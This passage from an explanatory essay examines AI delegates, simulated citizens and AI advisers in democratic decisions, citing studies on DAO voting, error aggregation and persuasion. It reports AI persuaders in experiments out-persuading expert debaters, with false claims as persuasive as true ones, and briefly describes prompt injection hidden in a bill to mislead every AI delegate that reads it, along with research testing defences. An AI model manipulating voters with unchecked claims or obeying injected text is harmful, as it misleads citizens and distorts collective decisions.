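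The 2024 study used GPT-4o. In a revised version, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a model from 2026, and accuracy with the interviews alone was 69.4 percent, almost the same as in the earlier version. The two versions may not have scored exactly the same questions, but newer models don't seem to have helped much. Adding people's answers to other survey questions helped more, raising accuracy by about three percentage points.

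The revised study also measured how simulated people differ from real ones. Simulations based on demographics gave the same answer as the person they represented on 61 percent of questions, but the same answer as a generic simulation, built without personal information, on 75 percent. For simulations based on both interviews and surveys, the figures were 73 and 64 percent. Even then, the simulated people's opinions followed their ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the real participants. Hidalgo wants delegates to free people from having to accept a party's whole bundle of positions, but delegates like these would follow the party line more closely than the people they represent.

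### Agents with votes on a blockchain

AI delegates already vote in some decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. Members of a DAO hold digital tokens and vote on matters such as how to spend its money. A blockchain, a shared record that no single member controls, stores the results. On the UOMI Network, agents vote on behalf of token holders under preset rules, according to *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026). Votes in a DAO often count in proportion to the tokens a member holds, so they are more like shareholder votes than city elections.

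*DAO-AI* (2025) tested AI agents on past votes, and their decisions matched the final outcome about 93 percent of the time. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a review, considers this the most systematic test so far and reports that it covered 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because if 90 percent of the proposals had passed, a program that always voted yes would have scored 90 percent. Matching the outcome is also the wrong test for a personal delegate, since one that always sided with the majority would score 100 percent while misrepresenting everyone in the minority.

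In many DAOs, few members vote. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) suggests that agents could vote for members who are asleep or on holiday, but warns that someone who trusts an agent too much may stop noticing when conditions change. *QOC DAO* (2025) would replace all human voters with agents that imitate whole groups of stakeholders and whose combined decision would be final. Members would not have agents of their own, so no member could correct or recall one.

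### When mistakes cancel out

Delegates can be wrong about many individuals and still get the overall result right. Take 100,000 people who vote through delegates on a plan that 51 percent of them support. Each delegate has a 77 percent chance of voting as its owner would, and the mistakes are independent, so one error makes no other more likely. The expected number of votes for the plan is

51,000 × 0.77 + 49,000 × 0.23 = 50,540

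The plan wins by about 1,080 votes instead of 2,000. Although 23,000 delegates get their owner's view wrong, chance typically moves the plan's total by only about 133 votes, so the wrong side would win about once in 40,000 such ballots. But in a town of 1,000 people, the wrong side would win about a third of the time.

Delegates that all run on the same LLM can also share a mistake. If the LLM misreads a clause in the plan and this moves three percent of all votes from yes to no, a result of 51 to 49 would become 48 to 52, and the plan would lose even if the delegates made no other mistakes. Adding more delegates doesn't help, because the new ones would make the same mistake. With the independent mistakes included, a shared mistake that moved just over half a percent of the votes would be enough to reverse the result.

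Shared mistakes are likely when millions of people use a few companies' models. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, describes two examples in *Building Political Superintelligence*. In Japan, AI models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because the models could read plenty of the party's website but few established newspapers. In Hall's experiment, an AI's recommendations on shareholder votes matched those of professional advisers fairly well, but small changes in a proposal's wording easily reversed the AI's recommendations. Someone drafting a bill could test a hundred wordings overnight on the model that citizens use, then publish the version that gets the most favorable recommendation.

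An attacker could also hide instructions to the LLM in the text it reads (prompt injection). One such sentence in a bill, if it worked, could mislead every AI delegate that reads it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies how these attacks can amplify some opinions or suppress others when an LLM looks for consensus, and tests defences, including detecting the injected text.

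### The case for an adviser

Political scientists have also applied the cancelling argument to human voters, reasoning that an electorate can choose well even if many voters are badly informed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy's Information Problem*, Ross (2025), a law professor at Berkeley, doubts that this still works in the United States. Voters have relied on shortcuts such as party labels and newspaper endorsements, but Ross argues that people with less education find these harder to use, and that polarisation has turned party labels into signs of identity that are a poor guide to whose policies would help a voter.

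Ross thinks LLMs could give voters a better shortcut. A voter could ask how her representative's record had affected people on her income and get an answer in plain words. Even people who never asked might benefit, because politicians would know that rivals and journalists could easily check their records. He adds that this works only if the law makes the models trustworthy, with good data and enough transparency.

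Hall has larger hopes for what he calls "political superintelligence", by which he means tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions understand trade-offs, contest power and act more effectively, not a machine that solves politics. An agent could watch school board meetings, flag decisions that affect its owner, claim benefits she had never applied for, and perhaps vote for her. Boston's parents would have benefited from an agent that warned them about the 7:15 school starts before the board voted.

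Hall and his colleagues found that agents given repetitive tasks more often took on the persona of aggrieved Marxists. He thinks an agent's stated values can drift as it works, though he doesn't think the agents were conscious. Reading council minutes all year is similarly repetitive. The companies that build the models also control them, so it is unclear whether an agent would pursue its owner's complaint against the company that made it. Hall wants people to experiment first where little is at stake, such as in DAOs and on school boards.

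### How well AI persuades

An AI adviser that can explain a bill can also argue for it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They first released it in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and have since revised it.

In the experiments on opinions, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. They then exchanged messages, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The best human persuaders could win £1,000. Some of the human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics and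 had weeks to prepare.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

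The bandwidth problem is the most likely explanation for the AI's lead. The AI's messages arrived almost instantly and averaged 294 words, which a typical adult needs over a minute to read. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or five or six per message. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

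False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the partner had made things up. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, compared with under 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But citizens would probably consult an AI adviser just before voting, so its influence would have little time to fade.

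The AI in these experiments had instructions to persuade, while a citizen's adviser should have instructions to inform. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long conversation. So the study measures what a dishonest adviser could do rather than what an ordinary one will do. Even an honest adviser would make many claims quickly to someone who can't check them, and any slant in its answers would reach all its users at once.

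The most damaging result for Ross is that people couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. A good shortcut leads voters to the choice they would make if fully informed, but users evidently can't judge whether an adviser does this. Someone else has to test the advisers, for example by checking their claims about past bills and comparing the advice they give to supporters and opponents. Slowing the advisers down would help, but even the limited AI was as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

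### Is a predicted choice a choice?

An AI adviser at least leaves the decision to the voter. The main objection to AI delegates, which vote on a citizen's behalf, is that a prediction of what she would choose is not her choice, because she might have changed her mind.

Park's participants answered almost one question in five differently after two weeks. Some of this was probably carelessness, but people also change their minds in response to evidence. In Taiwan's online assembly, support for one proposal fell by 27 points in an afternoon, and AI delegates trained that morning would have missed the change. A designer could train a delegate to predict what its owner would think after hearing the evidence, but checking the prediction would require the owner to hear the evidence, and then she could vote herself.

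Even perfect accuracy in predicting a citizen's votes would not fully answer the objection to AI delegates. A court must ask a defendant for his plea even if a psychologist is certain he will plead guilty. His plea counts because he could answer differently and is responsible for his answer. A voter whose delegate makes every decision keeps the same formal power but may never use it.

Defenders of AI delegates can reply that elected representatives also guess what people want, and know far less about each of them. But a representative can hear a new argument in a debate, change her vote and explain why to the people who elected her. An AI delegate meant to follow its owner's existing views can't change its vote in response to a debate without departing from those views.

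A better reply is that owners can inspect, correct and recall a delegate at any time, while voters may wait years to remove a politician. This argument works well for WeBuildAI, where a driver could learn that her model gives too much weight to distance and retrain it. It works less well for an LLM with a 6,500-word interview, because it has no short list of reasons to correct.

Checking also takes time, which the owner already lacked. If a delegate casts 500 votes a year and she spends two minutes on each, she needs almost 17 hours. If she checks 25 at random and the delegate is 90 percent accurate, she will find two or three of its 50 mistakes. The delegate could ask her about the votes it is least sure of, but this won't reveal mistakes it makes confidently. A recall is useful only if it comes before the vote takes effect, so any such system needs a delay between a delegate's decision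 and the result.

AI delegates are much better suited to deciding a charity's food deliveries than to voting on laws. The charity makes the same kind of choice repeatedly, so one mistake does limited harm, and participants can understand everything their models take into account. A law may be hard to reverse, and its most important effect may be one nobody mentioned when the delegates were trained.

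### Simulated publics

A government might simulate the whole public instead of using individual delegates. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) used simulated adults with different levels of skill to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model, small enough to run on a laptop, that predicts how groups of people will answer surveys. On new questions from familiar surveys, its predictions were slightly more accurate than the national figure. About 4.5 percent of its predicted answers would have had to change to match the real ones, compared with 5.6 percent for the national figure.

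Simulating citizens may be good enough as a cheap substitute for a poll, but it is a poor substitute for deliberation. Simulated people can draw only on what the model and its data contain, whereas the Boston students knew that some of them had to collect younger siblings, which the district's planners had left out. People who deliberate also learn about the issue and may come to trust the process or each other. Simulations do not have these effects.

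In the five social science experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, simulations based on interviews and surveys also overstated the effects, typically by a factor of almost five. A minister who tested a message on such simulations could expect public opinion to change much more than it actually would.

Officials could also very easily misuse a simulated panel to make a decision look legitimate. An official can run a simulation twenty times in a morning and publish only the run that agrees with him, which he couldn't do with real citizens' assemblies. If each run has a 5 percent chance of supporting his plan, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of the twenty will.

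Simulations are more useful for preparing real discussions. A new facilitator can practise with a simulated group whose members keep interrupting, and an organiser can look for objections the briefing papers missed. If simulated parents complain about a 7:15 school start, the district has good reason to ask real parents before settling the timetable.
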